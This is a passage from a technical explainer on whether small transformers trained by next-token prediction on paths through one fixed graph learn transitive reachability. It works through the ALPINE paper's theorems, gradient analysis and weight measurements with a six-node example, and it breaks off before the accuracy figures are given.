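# Whether transformers learn transitive reachability beyond the paths seen in training

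## Path-finding in a graph the model must remember

Reachability in a graph is transitive, meaning that if one route leads from A to B and another from B to C, then a route leads from A to C. Since 2024, several research groups have asked whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, learns this property from examples. They train a small model from scratch on written-out paths through one graph. The training text contains a path from A to B and a path from B to C, but no path from A to C. They then ask the model for a path from A to C.

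It isn't obvious whether the model should be able to find a path from A to C. The training text contains every link on the path, so in one sense the model has the information it needs. But no training example follows the first half of the path with C as the destination, and training only pushes the model to reproduce the examples.

Finding a path in a graph can represent other kinds of reasoning. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) gives the example that if sunlight causes photosynthesis and photosynthesis causes oxygen, then sunlight causes oxygen. If each concept is a point and each stated fact is an arrow, making this inference means finding a path. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to planning, and compares a mathematical proof to a path from the axioms to the theorem through the lemmas. In the experiments,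 the points are only numbers, so a model can't use facts about the world, and when it fails, researchers can check exactly which connections its training text contained.

### The task

The network is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of nodes joined by one-way edges in which no route returns to its start. Each experiment uses one fixed graph. The model never receives a list of the graph's edges, in training or at test time. It can learn about the graph only from example paths, and it stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

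The prompt here contains only two node names. In the more familiar kind of test, the prompt lists the edges of a new graph, followed by a question about them, so the edges remain in the context while the model answers.

In ALPINE, each training example is a line of tokens such as "s t s a b t", with a separate token for each node. The first token is the source, the second is the target, and the rest are a path from source to target, followed by a newline. At test time, the model is given "s t" and writes the rest one node at a time, without being able to backtrack. An answer is correct if it has the right format, follows only real edges, and ends at t. The path doesn't have to be the shortest one.

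A six-node graph is enough to show everything that matters. Its edges are

1→2, 2→3, 2→6, 3→4, 4→5

which makes a line from 1 to 5 with one side turning, at node 2, into the dead end 6. The training text consists of seven sequences. Five of them are the single edges: "1 2 1 2", "2 3 2 3", "2 6 2 6", "3 4 3 4" and "4 5 4 5". The other two are "1 3 1 2 3" and "3 5 3 4 5".

When the prompt is "1 5", the only correct completion is "1 2 3 4 5". This is the opening question with A = 1, B = 3 and C = 5, since the training text has a path from 1 to 3 and a path from 3 to 5, but none from 1 to 5. Nodes 1, 3 and 4 have one outgoing edge each, so those steps take no planning. Node 2 has edges to both 3 and 6, and a model that moves to 6 can't reach 5. The answer in this graph therefore depends on whether the model gives 3 a higher probability than 6 when the current node is 2 and the target is 5.

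Wang and colleagues use larger graphs in their experiments, with 100 to 500 numbered nodes. They include each possible edge from a lower number to a higher one with probability 0.05. They then assign each reachable source-target pair to the training set or the test set with equal probability. For every training pair, they write out 20 random paths, choosing each next node uniformly from the neighbours that can still reach the target. They also include every edge in the training text as its own path, regardless of the random split.

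Because of that last precaution, a model's failure on a held-out pair can't be due to an edge that never occurred in training. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, take the same precaution in a very similar task, where each sequence names the goal first and then gives the path from the start node. Their sequences also end with a token for "path" or "no path", since their training text includes pairs with no connection. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, keep the ALPINE format on 100-node graphs with an edge probability of 0.1. They train on all single edges but only 10% of the reachable pairs, to leave more held-out pairs for testing.

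Roy and Saparov study a simpler task, in which the model receives two node tokens and should output "Y" or "N" for whether a path exists. They found that performance depended heavily on the shape of the graph. Four-layer transformers did well on low-dimensional grids but struggled on graphs made of many separate chains. In a grid, each node can be given coordinates such that one node reaches another exactly when none of the second node's coordinates is smaller than the corresponding coordinate of the first. A single number per node is not enough for separate chains such as A→B→C and D→E→F, because any two numbers can be ordered, so the numbers for A and D would imply a path in at least one direction when neither node reaches the other.

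Their result is only partly relevant to the opening question, because a yes-or-no answer leaves no room to write down intermediate nodes, and a "Y" for two distant nodes gives the model a long-range connection that a path-finding model might have to work out itself. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect the same answer for all graphs.

### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, and adds a second vector for the token's position. It then applies two kinds of processing to the resulting vectors.

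An attention layer moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights that sum to 1 for that position and every earlier one, then uses them to take a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions. Training determines how the weight is distributed. In this task, the target is always second in the sequence and the current node is last, so the target can influence the choice of the next step only through attention.

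A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned constants, and sets negative entries to zero. It then multiplies by a second learned matrix and adds another set of constants. The model adds each layer's output to the vector already at that position. Wang and colleagues stack one to six pairs of attention and feed-forward layers, while Khona and colleagues mostly use two.

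At the end the model converts the vector at the last position into one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σₗ exp(z(l))

where l runs over all tokens. Only the differences between scores matter. Suppose the sequence so far is "1 3 1 2", and node 3 has a score of 2, node 6 a score of 0, and everything else a score far below. Then node 3 gets a probability of about 0.88 and node 6 about 0.12. Wang and colleagues draw the next token at random in these proportions, so a model that merely leans the right way will still go wrong some of the time.

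Training uses next-token prediction: the model must predict each token of a sequence from the tokens before it. For a sequence u₁, u₂, …, u_N the loss is

L = −Σₙ log p(uₙ₊₁ | u₁ … uₙ)

with n running from 1 to N−1. Researchers call this the cross-entropy loss. After "1 3 1 2" the training text continues with 3, and the scores above give that token a loss of about 0.13. Had nodes 3 and 6 tied, the loss would have been about 0.69. Gradient descent, the training procedure, changes the weights in small steps that lower the total. No term in the formula concerns the graph, or whether a path arrives where it should. The loss compares one token at a time with the training text, and a good part of the later disagreement turns on what that comparison can and can't teach.

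### Adjacency and reachability

A correct next step has to pass two tests. An edge must lead to it from the current node, and the target must still be within reach from there. Two tables hold the answers. The adjacency matrix records the edges and the reachability matrix records which nodes can get to which targets:

- A^true(i, k) = 1 if the graph has an edge from i to k, and 0 otherwise
- R^true(t, k) = 1 if k can reach t, and 0 otherwise

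The first index of the second table is the target, so each row lists the nodes that can reach that target. Every node counts as reaching itself, since otherwise the final step onto the target would fail the test.

Wang and colleagues give a simple procedure for finding a path using both tables: from the current node i, collect every k with A(i, k) = 1 and R(t, k) = 1, pick one at random, and repeat until the path reaches t. In the six-node graph with target 5, the adjacency row of node 2 contains 3 and 6, and the reachability row of target 5 contains 1 through 5. Only node 3 is in both, so the procedure moves to 3 and avoids the dead end at node 6.

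A model in training has no access to the true tables, only to the example paths, so the definitions need counterparts that refer to those examples alone. In a training sequence u₁ … u_N (leaving out the newline), u₁ is the source, u₂ is the target, and the path itself begins at u₃. Zhong and colleagues give the formulas in this form:

- A^obs(i, k) = 1 if some training sequence has uₙ = i and uₙ₊₁ = k for an n from 3 to N−1, and 0 otherwise
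- R^obs(t, k) = 1 if some training sequence has u₂ = t and uₙ = k for an n from 4 to N, and 0 otherwise

These are the observed adjacency and the observed reachability. The second definition counts only nodes from position 4 onward, so it leaves out the source of a path, at position 3, even though the path shows that the source reaches the target. This looks odd for a graph, but it fits what the model has to predict, because the token at position 3 only copies the first token and moves that depend on the target begin at position 4.

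For the six-node example the observed adjacency matrix is

| from \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

and it equals the true one, because every edge is in the training text. Reachability comes out very differently. In the next table a 1 marks an observed entry, a dash marks a connection that exists in the graph but has no observed entry, and a 0 marks a connection that doesn't exist.

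| target \ node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The training text supplies 7 of the 18 true entries. Some of the gaps result from how observed entries are defined. Node 1 appears only as a source, so its column has no observed entries. The pair (4, 3) is missing even though the step from 3 to 4 occurs twice in the training text. In "3 4 3 4", node 3 is the source, and in "3 5 3 4 5", the stated target is 5, so the sequence adds nothing to the row for target 4. Wang and colleagues give an example of the same effect, in which the sequence "0 9 0 2 3 9" passes from 2 to 3 but adds no observed entry for node 2 under target 3.

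The missing entry (5, 2) is a more serious gap. One sequence goes through 2 to reach 3, and another goes from 3 to 5, so only joining the two shows that 2 reaches 5. Transitive reachability here means reachability that follows only from path segments seen separately. The missing entry affects the one real choice in the graph, which is between 3 and 6 when the target is 5 and the current node is 2. The observed row for target 5 contains only 4 and 5, so if the hand-written procedure uses the observed tables instead of the true ones, it finds no next node that passes both tests.

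### How far a pair lies from the training data

To sort test questions by difficulty, Wang and colleagues give each source-target pair (s, t) a degree. The word has nothing to do with the number of edges at a node, which is its usual meaning in graph theory. It measures how many steps s is from a node with observed reachability to t:

- degree 0: R^obs(t, s) = 1
- degree 1: the pair is not of degree 0, but some node u has A^obs(s, u) = 1 and R^obs(t, u) = 1
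- degree 2: the pair is of neither degree 0 nor degree 1, but some node u has A^obs(s, u) = 1 and the pair (u, t) is of degree 1
- degree 3: every other reachable pair, so strictly "3 or more"

For target 5, the example graph has one pair of each degree from 0 to 3. Node 4 has an observed entry, so (4, 5) has degree 0. Node 3 has none, but it has an edge to 4, so (3, 5) has degree 1. Node 2 has edges to 3 and 6. Neither has an observed entry, but (3, 5) has degree 1, so (2, 5) has degree 2. The remaining pair, (1, 5), has degree 3.

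The degree depends on the training data as much as on the graph, so it doesn't always match distance, although the two rise together in that row of the table. Nodes 3 and 6 are both two edges from node 1, yet (1, 3) has degree 1 and (1, 6) has degree 2, because the training text includes a path to 3 through 2 but no such path to 6. Adding the single sequence "2 5 2 3 4 5" would give node 3 an observed entry under target 5. The pairs (3, 5), (2, 5) and (1, 5) would then drop to degrees 0, 1 and 2, even though the graph's edges hadn't changed.

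A model that had stored only the observed tables would have a sound basis for its first step at degrees 0 and 1, but not at degree 2 or above. At degree 0, some training path to t runs through s, and the node after s on that path is a first move that both tables support. At degree 1, there is such a move by definition. From degree 2 upwards, no first move has support in both tables. The pairs of degree 2 and 3 are therefore the ones that test whether a model joins separate segments.

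All five held-out pairs in the six-node graph are of this kind. Pairs (1, 6), (2, 4) and (2, 5) have degree 2, and (1, 4) and (1, 5) have degree 3. A random graph with dense training data can be much easier for the model. In ALPINE's 100-node graph, no test pair had degree 3 or more. High average accuracy over all held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence of transitive reasoning, since much of it can come from pairs that need no joining.

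### Three positions

Two 2024 studies raised the question in this form and reached different answers. Wang and colleagues, in the ALPINE project, argue that models trained on next-token prediction store observed adjacency and observed reachability but do not derive other reachability relations. Khona and colleagues were studying stepwise inference, in which a model writes out the intermediate nodes before answering. They report that their models do join segments of training paths, one step at a time, on pairs absent from training. Zhong and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ALPINE, accept its diagnosis and attribute the failure to the training objective. They argue that a model trained to predict several future tokens at each position can learn connections that next-token prediction misses.

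## The argument that next-token training stores only observed connections

Wang and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer could find a path for every reachable pair if its weights held the true adjacency and reachability tables. They then work out how training changes the weights, and find that it does not increase any reachability entry that follows only from joining two paths. So the limit they describe is on what a model learns from examples, since the architecture can represent the whole reachability table.

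### What one layer can represent

The positive result uses the hand-written procedure from the previous section (Algorithm 1 in the paper), which repeatedly steps from the current node to any neighbour that can reach the target. With the true tables, this always works. If the current node can reach the target, the next node on some route there is a neighbour that can reach it too. So a legal step always exists, and it leads to another node that can reach the target. In an acyclic graph the path can't visit a node twice, so it arrives in at most |V| − 1 steps, where |V| is the number of nodes.

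The procedure checks only one step ahead, which is enough because the reachability table already contains the result of every search. If a model has this table, choosing the next step is no harder when the target is ten edges away than when it is two.

Theorem 2 turns the procedure into a transformer. For any graph and any error rate ε above zero, there is a model with one layer and one attention head that writes a valid path for every reachable pair with probability at least 1 − ε. Its embeddings need only |V| + 2 entries. The proof sets the weights by hand, and leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vectors that standard transformers apply:

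1. Each token becomes a vector with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in all the others (a "one-hot" vector). One extra coordinate marks the target. It holds a large number c₀ at the second position and 0 everywhere else.
2. The attention weights depend only on that extra coordinate. At the last position of a sequence of n tokens, the weight on the target is exp(c₀) / (exp(c₀) + n − 1). For the sequence "1 5 1 2" and c₀ = 10, that is about 0.9999.
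3. The value matrix, which determines what attention passes along, holds the reachability table multiplied by a constant c. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix picks out one row, so the target's vector picks out the target's row. Attention therefore adds c · R(t, k) to entry k of the vector at the last position.
4. The feed-forward layer now has to find the current node in a vector that mixes two things. The current node's entry is c + 1, since that node can reach the target and also has its own 1. Every other entry is 0 or c. Subtracting c everywhere and setting negative values to zero leaves a single 1, at the current node. The layer's second matrix holds c times the adjacency table, so this 1 picks out the current node's row.
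5. The model adds the results. Node k ends up with the score c · R(t, k) + c · A(i, k), where i is the current node, plus an extra 1 if k is the current node itself.

A node that passes both tests scores 2c, and any other node scores at most c + 1. For large c, softmax gives nearly all the probability to the nodes that pass both. In the six-node graph, with current node 2, target 5 and c = 10, node 3 scores 20. Nodes 1, 4 and 5 can reach the target but aren't neighbours of 2, so they score 10. Node 6 is a neighbour of 2 but can't reach the target, so it also scores 10. Node 2 scores 11. With these scores, softmax gives node 3 a probability of about 0.9997.

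Errors could still build up over a long path. On a DAG, keeping the error at each step below ε/|V| keeps the total below ε, because no path has more than |V| − 1 steps. The proof also covers graphs with cycles, where a path could revisit nodes before reaching the target. It omits the details of two predictions that follow other rules, copying the source after "s t" and writing the newline after the target, but Wang and colleagues note that position information and attention can handle both.

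In this construction, someone who already knows the graph writes the tables into the weights, but a model in training has to learn them from example paths.

### The simplified model

To follow the training, Wang and colleagues strip the transformer down until its gradient fits on one line. They make these changes to a model with one layer and one head:

- They fix the attention by hand, with all of its weight on the target, and drop the positional embeddings. In the one-layer models they trained normally, attention did concentrate on the target, especially in the more accurate ones.
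- They remove layer normalisation, and replace the feed-forward layer with multiplication by a single matrix, W^M. This layer reads only the current token. In a standard transformer it would also receive the output of attention.
- They use one-hot vectors as embeddings and read the scores directly off the final vector, so there is one coordinate per token. They count only the loss for predicting the next node on the path.

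With W^V for the value matrix, i for the current node and j for the target, the score of a possible next node k is

z(k) = W^M(i, k) + W^V(j, k)

The entries of W^M are the current-node weights, and those of W^V are the target weights. The formula has the same shape as the sum in Theorem 2, with W^M replacing the adjacency table and W^V replacing the reachability table. But both matrices start as arbitrary numbers, and only training can make them resemble those tables.

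The score has no entry for a combination of current node and target. When the current node is 2 and the target is 5, the model may favour node 3 over node 6 simply because 2→3 is a common move. Any preference due to the target has to come from row 5 of W^V, which is the same for every current node.

The simplified model also cannot work out a missing entry when it answers. Deriving a two-step connection from a table of edges requires checking every possible node in between, which is equivalent to multiplying the table, as a matrix, by itself. The model only looks up one row in each matrix and adds them. It has no step that combines "3 leads to 4" with "4 can reach 5" into "3 can reach 5", so W^V(5, 3) can be high only if training made it high.

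### The loss as a matter of counting

In this model the order of the training text no longer matters, and neither does anything on a path before the current node. All the loss depends on is how often each kind of move occurs. Let N(i, j, k) be the number of times the text moves from i to k on a path whose stated target is j. The seven sequences of the six-node example contain nine moves:

| current node i | target j | next node k | N(i, j, k) |
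|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Write N(i, j) for the number of moves from i with target j, whatever the next node, and p(k | i, j) for the probability that softmax assigns to k. Each move from i to k with target j adds −log p(k | i, j) to the loss. The logarithm splits the softmax fraction into its numerator and denominator, so the total is

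L = −Σ N(i, j, k) · [W^M(i, k) + W^V(j, k)] + Σ N(i, j) · log Σₗ exp(W^M(i, l) + W^V(j, l))

where the first sum runs over all i, j and k, and the second over all i and j.

The gradient says how the loss changes when one weight changes slightly. The weight W^V(j, k) occurs in the first sum once for every move to k with target j. In the second sum it occurs inside the logarithm, and the derivative of the log of a sum of exponentials with respect to one score is exactly that score's softmax probability. This gives

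∂L/∂W^V(j, k) = −Σᵢ N(i, j, k) + Σᵢ N(i, j) · p(k | i, j)

The first term is minus the number of moves to k that appear in the text on paths to j. The second is the number of such moves that the model predicts. Gradient descent changes a weight in the direction opposite to its gradient, so the weight rises when the text contains more of these moves than the model predicts, and falls when it contains fewer. The formula for W^M(i, k) is the same, except that the sums run over the targets j.

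Theorem 3 reads the sign off this formula. For the target weights there are three cases:

- No training path has j as its target. Both terms are then zero, and row j of W^V keeps its starting values.
- Some training paths have j as their target, but none of them ever moves to k. The first term is zero. The second is positive, because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Every step of training lowers W^V(j, k).
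- Some path to j does move to k. If W^V(j, k) falls low enough, the model expects almost no moves to k while the text still contains some, so the gradient turns negative and training pushes the weight back up.

The same cases apply to the current-node weights, with the current node in place of the target. In the six-node example, no path has 1 as its target, so row 1 of W^V never changes. Nodes 5 and 6 have no outgoing moves, so rows 5 and 6 of W^M never change either.

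The last two cases differ in whether the text contains at least one move to k on a path to j, which is the definition of observed reachability. Likewise, observed adjacency separates the cases for the current-node weights.

This does no harm for adjacency, because the training text includes every edge, so the entries that training always pushes down all belong to edges that don't exist. For reachability, those entries include both nodes that can't reach the target and nodes that can reach it but that no training path to that target moves to. The gradient has no term that distinguishes the two groups.

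### The gradient for target 5

The row for target 5 in the example contains both kinds. Three moves in the training text have target 5. The sequence "3 5 3 4 5" moves from 3 to 4 and then from 4 to 5, and "4 5 4 5" moves from 4 to 5 again, so N(3, 5, 4) = 1 and N(4, 5, 5) = 2.

Suppose that all weights start at zero, and leave out the newline, so that there are six possible next tokens. Every node then has probability 1/6 at each move. Over the three moves the model expects each node 3 × 1/6 = 0.5 times, and the gradient for each node is 0.5 minus the number of moves to it in the text:

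| node k | can it reach 5? | moves to k in the text | expected moves | gradient on W^V(5, k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | yes | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | yes | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | yes | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | no | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The gradients sum to zero because adding the same amount to every entry of a row doesn't change any probability. The first step of training raises the weights for nodes 4 and 5 and lowers the other four by equal amounts. Node 3 is two edges from the target, but its weight falls by as much as the weight for node 6, which is a dead end.

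In this example, later steps never separate them, even as the model learns more about the graph. After the first step, the gradient on W^V(5, 3) is p(3 | 3, 5) + 2 · p(3 | 4, 5), which depends on rows 3 and 4 of W^M as well as on row 5 of W^V. Moves from nodes 3 and 4 have only 4 and 5 as targets, and no other moves have those targets. So the updates to rows 3 and 4 of W^M and rows 4 and 5 of W^V depend on no other rows.

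The moves that train these rows always lead to node 4 or node 5, so swapping the entries for nodes 3 and 6 in all four rows would not change the loss. If the two entries in each row start out equal, they therefore receive equal gradients and stay equal at every step. So W^V(5, 3) equals W^V(5, 6) throughout training. With small random starting weights, the two would differ slightly, but the difference would be as likely to favour node 6 as node 3.

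Training on "3 5 3 4 5", a path from 3 to 5, teaches the model nothing about whether 3 is a good node to visit on the way to 5, because the model uses separate weights for moves out of 3 and moves into 3. The sequence trains row 3 of W^M, which governs moves out of 3. The entry W^V(5, 3) governs moves into 3 on a path to 5, and the sequence contains no such move.

This matters at node 2, where the model has to choose between 3 and 6. With target 5, the two target weights cancel and the difference in score is

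z(3) − z(6) = W^M(2, 3) − W^M(2, 6)

The target no longer affects the prediction. The model may still favour 3, and at first it does, because the text moves from 2 to 3 twice and from 2 to 6 only once, so the starting gradients on these two weights are −1.5 and −0.5. This is a preference for the more frequent edge. Adding two more copies of "2 6 2 6" to the training text would reverse it without changing row 5 of W^V.

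The other nodes compete as well. The next table gives the scores for current node 2 and target 5 after a single gradient step of size 1 from zero weights:

| next node k | W^M(2, k) | W^V(5, k) | score | probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.12 |

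Node 3, the correct choice, has the same score as the target, node 5, even though node 2 has no edge to node 5. Node 3 gets its score from an edge seen in training, node 5 gets its score from appearing on training paths to node 5, and no node scores from both sources. After the same step, a model at node 3 with target 5 does much better because both matrices raise node 4's score. Node 4 scores about 2.2, compared with 1.2 for node 5, the second-highest, and its probability is already 0.64.

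These numbers would change with more training, but Wang and colleagues describe the same competition for every pair of degree 2 or above, where no neighbour of the source has high weights in both matrices. The highest score then goes to a neighbour that the model hasn't learned to connect with the target, or to a node on the way to the target that isn't a neighbour. They therefore expect lower accuracy on those pairs.

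### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 3 holds for any set of training paths and at any point in training. This is a fairly strong result about gradient descent, but it covers only the sign of each gradient, and only in the simplified model.

The theorem establishes that training never pushes the entry for an unobserved connection upward, whether the connection is true or false, but it doesn't establish where the weights end up. An entry that training always lowers falls more and more slowly, because its gradient shrinks along with the probability of the node. Its speed also depends on W^M, so in a larger graph two unobserved entries can fall at different rates. The exact tie between nodes 3 and 6 comes from the symmetry of the example, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues write only that training "tends to" make the observed entries higher than the others.

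Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with the earlier one, note in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that the earlier results did not specify which solution a model converges to. They drop the assumption that the score is a sum and let it be any function of the target and the current node. The loss is then lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, N(i, j, k) / N(i, j), for every combination of current node and target that occurs there. For combinations that never occur, any output gives the same loss, and the result doesn't establish which output gradient descent would choose. The ALPINE paper argues in its discussion that storing unobserved reachability would raise the training loss, which is a stronger claim and separate from Theorem 3.

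The simplifications also need checking against real transformers, because a standard feed-forward layer is not linear and receives the target and the current node mixed together. Its output therefore need not split into a part for each. Wang and colleagues tested this on their trained one-layer models by comparing the layer's output for the mixture with the sum of its outputs for each one separately. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was between 0.87 and 0.93 depending on graph size, so the sum is a good but inexact approximation.

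One-hot embeddings may be the more important assumption, because they make every entry of W^V a separate parameter. An ordinary transformer learns a vector for each token, and changing the vector for node 3 affects every score that involves node 3, so information could in principle pass from one entry to another. The symmetry argument above would no longer apply, since moves to node 3 on paths to other targets would also change its score for target 5.

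Work on a related problem gives some evidence that the leak is small. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, study why a language model that has learned "A is the parent of B" can fail to conclude that B is the child of A. They prove that a version of this failure occurs in a simple model whose embeddings are random, fixed and only nearly perpendicular. If the embeddings have enough dimensions, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the reversed statement stays high. In their experiments, a number of dimensions on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size was enough.

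In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues apply the method to transitivity. After separate training on "A implies B" and "B implies C", a one-layer transformer struggles to conclude that A implies C without writing out the intermediate step, because training on the separate statements does little to raise the weight from A to C. By Wang and colleagues' analysis, a path-finding model has the same difficulty even though it writes out its intermediate steps. Its move at node 2 still depends on a direct weight, the one between target 5 and node 3, and it has to make that move before it has written anything that could help.

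Depth is a bigger gap in the proof. The theorem covers a single layer of a kind that can only look things up, but in a deeper model, a later layer can use an earlier layer's output. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can compute connectivity in graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L. Its method is equivalent to taking powers of the adjacency matrix, which is the operation missing from the one-layer model. The paper also shows that training can find this method if most of the training graphs are within the model's capacity. This result doesn't contradict Theorem 3, because each training example in the paper is a graph, while in ALPINE the model has to remember one graph from paths. But it means that nobody can extend the theorem to deeper models just by assuming that several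 layers behave like one.

For deeper models, the claim therefore rests on experiments. Wang and colleagues report much lower accuracy at degree 2 and above in most of their settings, including models with six layers. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) supports the claim with a more recent test in a different setting, an artificial world where one action always has the same effect as two others in sequence. Transformers trained on next-state prediction in this world got 0% of the held-out cases of the combined action right, even when training had included the two-step route for each of those cases.

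The strength of the paper's claim also varies between versions. The abstract on Microsoft's page describes a "potential limitation", while the version in the NeurIPS proceedings describes a "fundamental limitation of current Transformer architectures". Theorems 2 and 3 on their own don't support the stronger wording, because Theorem 2 shows that the architecture can hold the full reachability table, and Theorem 3 concerns the effect of one training objective on a reduced version of the architecture.

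Researchers can test the theory by examining the weights of a trained model. If the theory is correct, the target weights for true but unobserved connections should look like those for connections that don't exist, and both should be clearly lower than the weights for observed connections.

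## What trained models store and where they fail

Theorem 3 does not determine the final values of the weights. Wang and colleagues measured them, first in the simplified model, which contains the two matrices explicitly, and then in ordinary transformers, where they had to reconstruct the matrices.

### One graph and three training sets

The simplified model was trained on three different sets of paths through a single ten-node graph. The smallest contained only the single edges, a larger one added 20% of the longer paths, and the largest contained every possible path.

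All three sets include every edge, so the observed adjacency matrix equals the true one in each case. The observed reachability matrix differs greatly between sets. In the single-edge set, only the target ever follows the source, so each target's only observed entry is for itself. In the set with every path, the only missing entries are for nodes with no incoming edges, because those nodes can appear only as sources.

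The current-node weights matched the adjacency matrix in all three runs. The target weights changed with the training set, matching the observed reachability matrix each time. The graph was the same in every run, so if the model could derive longer connections from the edges, the target weights should have stayed much the same.

This test is very small, and its evidence is a set of heat maps that the reader compares by eye. The simplified model also cannot combine entries, so a better result would have been surprising. The measurements on ordinary transformers are more informative.

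### Reading the tables out of a transformer

Wang and colleagues trained transformers with one to six layers and one to six attention heads on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, using 120-dimensional embeddings. Accuracy, averaged over 10,000 trials, fell as the graphs grew, hardly changed with the number of heads, and improved at most slightly with more layers. They therefore examined the weights of models with one layer and one head, which are the easiest to analyze.

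These models concentrate their attention on the target, as the simplified model assumes. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models with two heads on the same kind of task. In their next-token models with 384-dimensional embeddings, the node just before the current one received 0.88 times as much attention as the other intermediate nodes did on average. So the models don't seem to pay special attention to the previous node, which fits the assumption that only the current node and the target matter.

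If attention passes on only the target, the vector at the last position has two ingredients. Write x(i) for the embedding of the current node i, v(j) for the vector that attention passes on when the target is j, and Wₒ for the matrix that turns the final vector into scores. Leaving out layer normalisation, the scores are approximately

[FFN(x(i) + v(j)) + x(i) + v(j)] · Wₒ

where FFN is the feed-forward layer. The last two terms already belong to the current node and the target separately. Only the feed-forward term mixes them, and Wang and colleagues replace it with FFN(x(i)) + FFN(v(j)). Collecting the terms gives one matrix for each ingredient:

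- row i of W^M′ = [FFN(x(i)) + x(i)] · Wₒ
- row j of W^V′ = [FFN(v(j)) + v(j)] · Wₒ

The primes mark these as reconstructions. In the simplified model, where the feed-forward layer is a single matrix, the reconstructions correspond to W^M and W^V. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the trained weights, so one can compute both tables in full from a single model without running it on any prompts.

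The method is only as accurate as the replacement in the feed-forward term. Even on 100-node graphs, where the cosine similarity was highest at 0.926, about 14% of the squared length of the real output lies outside the direction of the sum. The reconstruction misses any effect that depends jointly on the current node and the target, and a model could in principle store a rule such as "at node 2, on the way to 5, prefer 3" in that form. Measuring accuracy on held-out pairs would reveal such a rule, because accuracy depends on the whole model, not only the part the reconstruction captures.

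The reconstruction works well for adjacency. In the part of W^M′ that Wang and colleagues show for the 100-node graph, the large entries correspond exactly to the graph's edges. The match is looser for bigger graphs. Each row of the matrix is a 120-dimensional vector multiplied by Wₒ, so the matrix's rank can't exceed 120, and it can only approximate an adjacency table with a higher rank. Even then, almost all edges have large entries. The gap between the average weights for edges and non-edges grew during training until the model converged.

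### The weights for unobserved connections

To test the prediction about reachability, Wang and colleagues sorted the entries of W^V′ into three groups:

- observed connections
- connections that exist in the graph but have no observed entry
- connections that don't exist

They compared only nodes whose number is no higher than the target's. All edges run from lower to higher numbers, so a higher-numbered node cannot reach the target, and including such nodes would have filled the last group with easy cases. They also limited the comparison to graphs of 100 and 200 nodes, because in larger graphs the model's approximation of the reachability table was too rough to show differences between the groups.

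The observed connections had clearly higher average weights. The true but unobserved connections had almost the same average weight as connections that don't exist. This is the central finding behind the first position, and it matches the six-node example, where training treated nodes 3 and 6 alike even though one was a useful step and the other a dead end.

The finding also addresses two of the doubts about the proof. The trained models had an ordinary non-linear feed-forward layer and used learned embeddings instead of one-hot vectors. The 200-node graphs had more nodes than the embeddings had dimensions, so the embeddings couldn't all be perpendicular, and some information could have passed from observed entries to unobserved ones. The averages show little sign of this.

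Comparing average weights doesn't show how widely the weights vary within each group. A few unobserved connections could have high weights and barely change the mean of a large group.

Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern after next-token training in a simplified model of a 20-node graph. Edges stood out in W^M and observed connections in W^V. In the same kind of model, however, multi-token prediction raised the weights for unobserved connections, so the target weights can store such connections when training teaches them.

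### Accuracy by degree

Low weights matter only if they lead to wrong paths. Wang and colleagues report lower accuracy at degree 2 and above, which suggests that low weights do cause errors, but they present these results in colour-coded charts. Zhong and colleagues (2025) give exact figures from repeating the next-token experiment as a baseline for their own method.

Their random DAGs had 100 nodes and an edge probability of 0.1, which gives about 495 edges each. They trained on 20 random paths for each pair in the 10% training split, plus all the single edges. The model had one layer, one head and 120-dimensional embeddings. They averaged the results over 50 graphs for degrees 0 and 1, and over 200 graphs for higher degrees.

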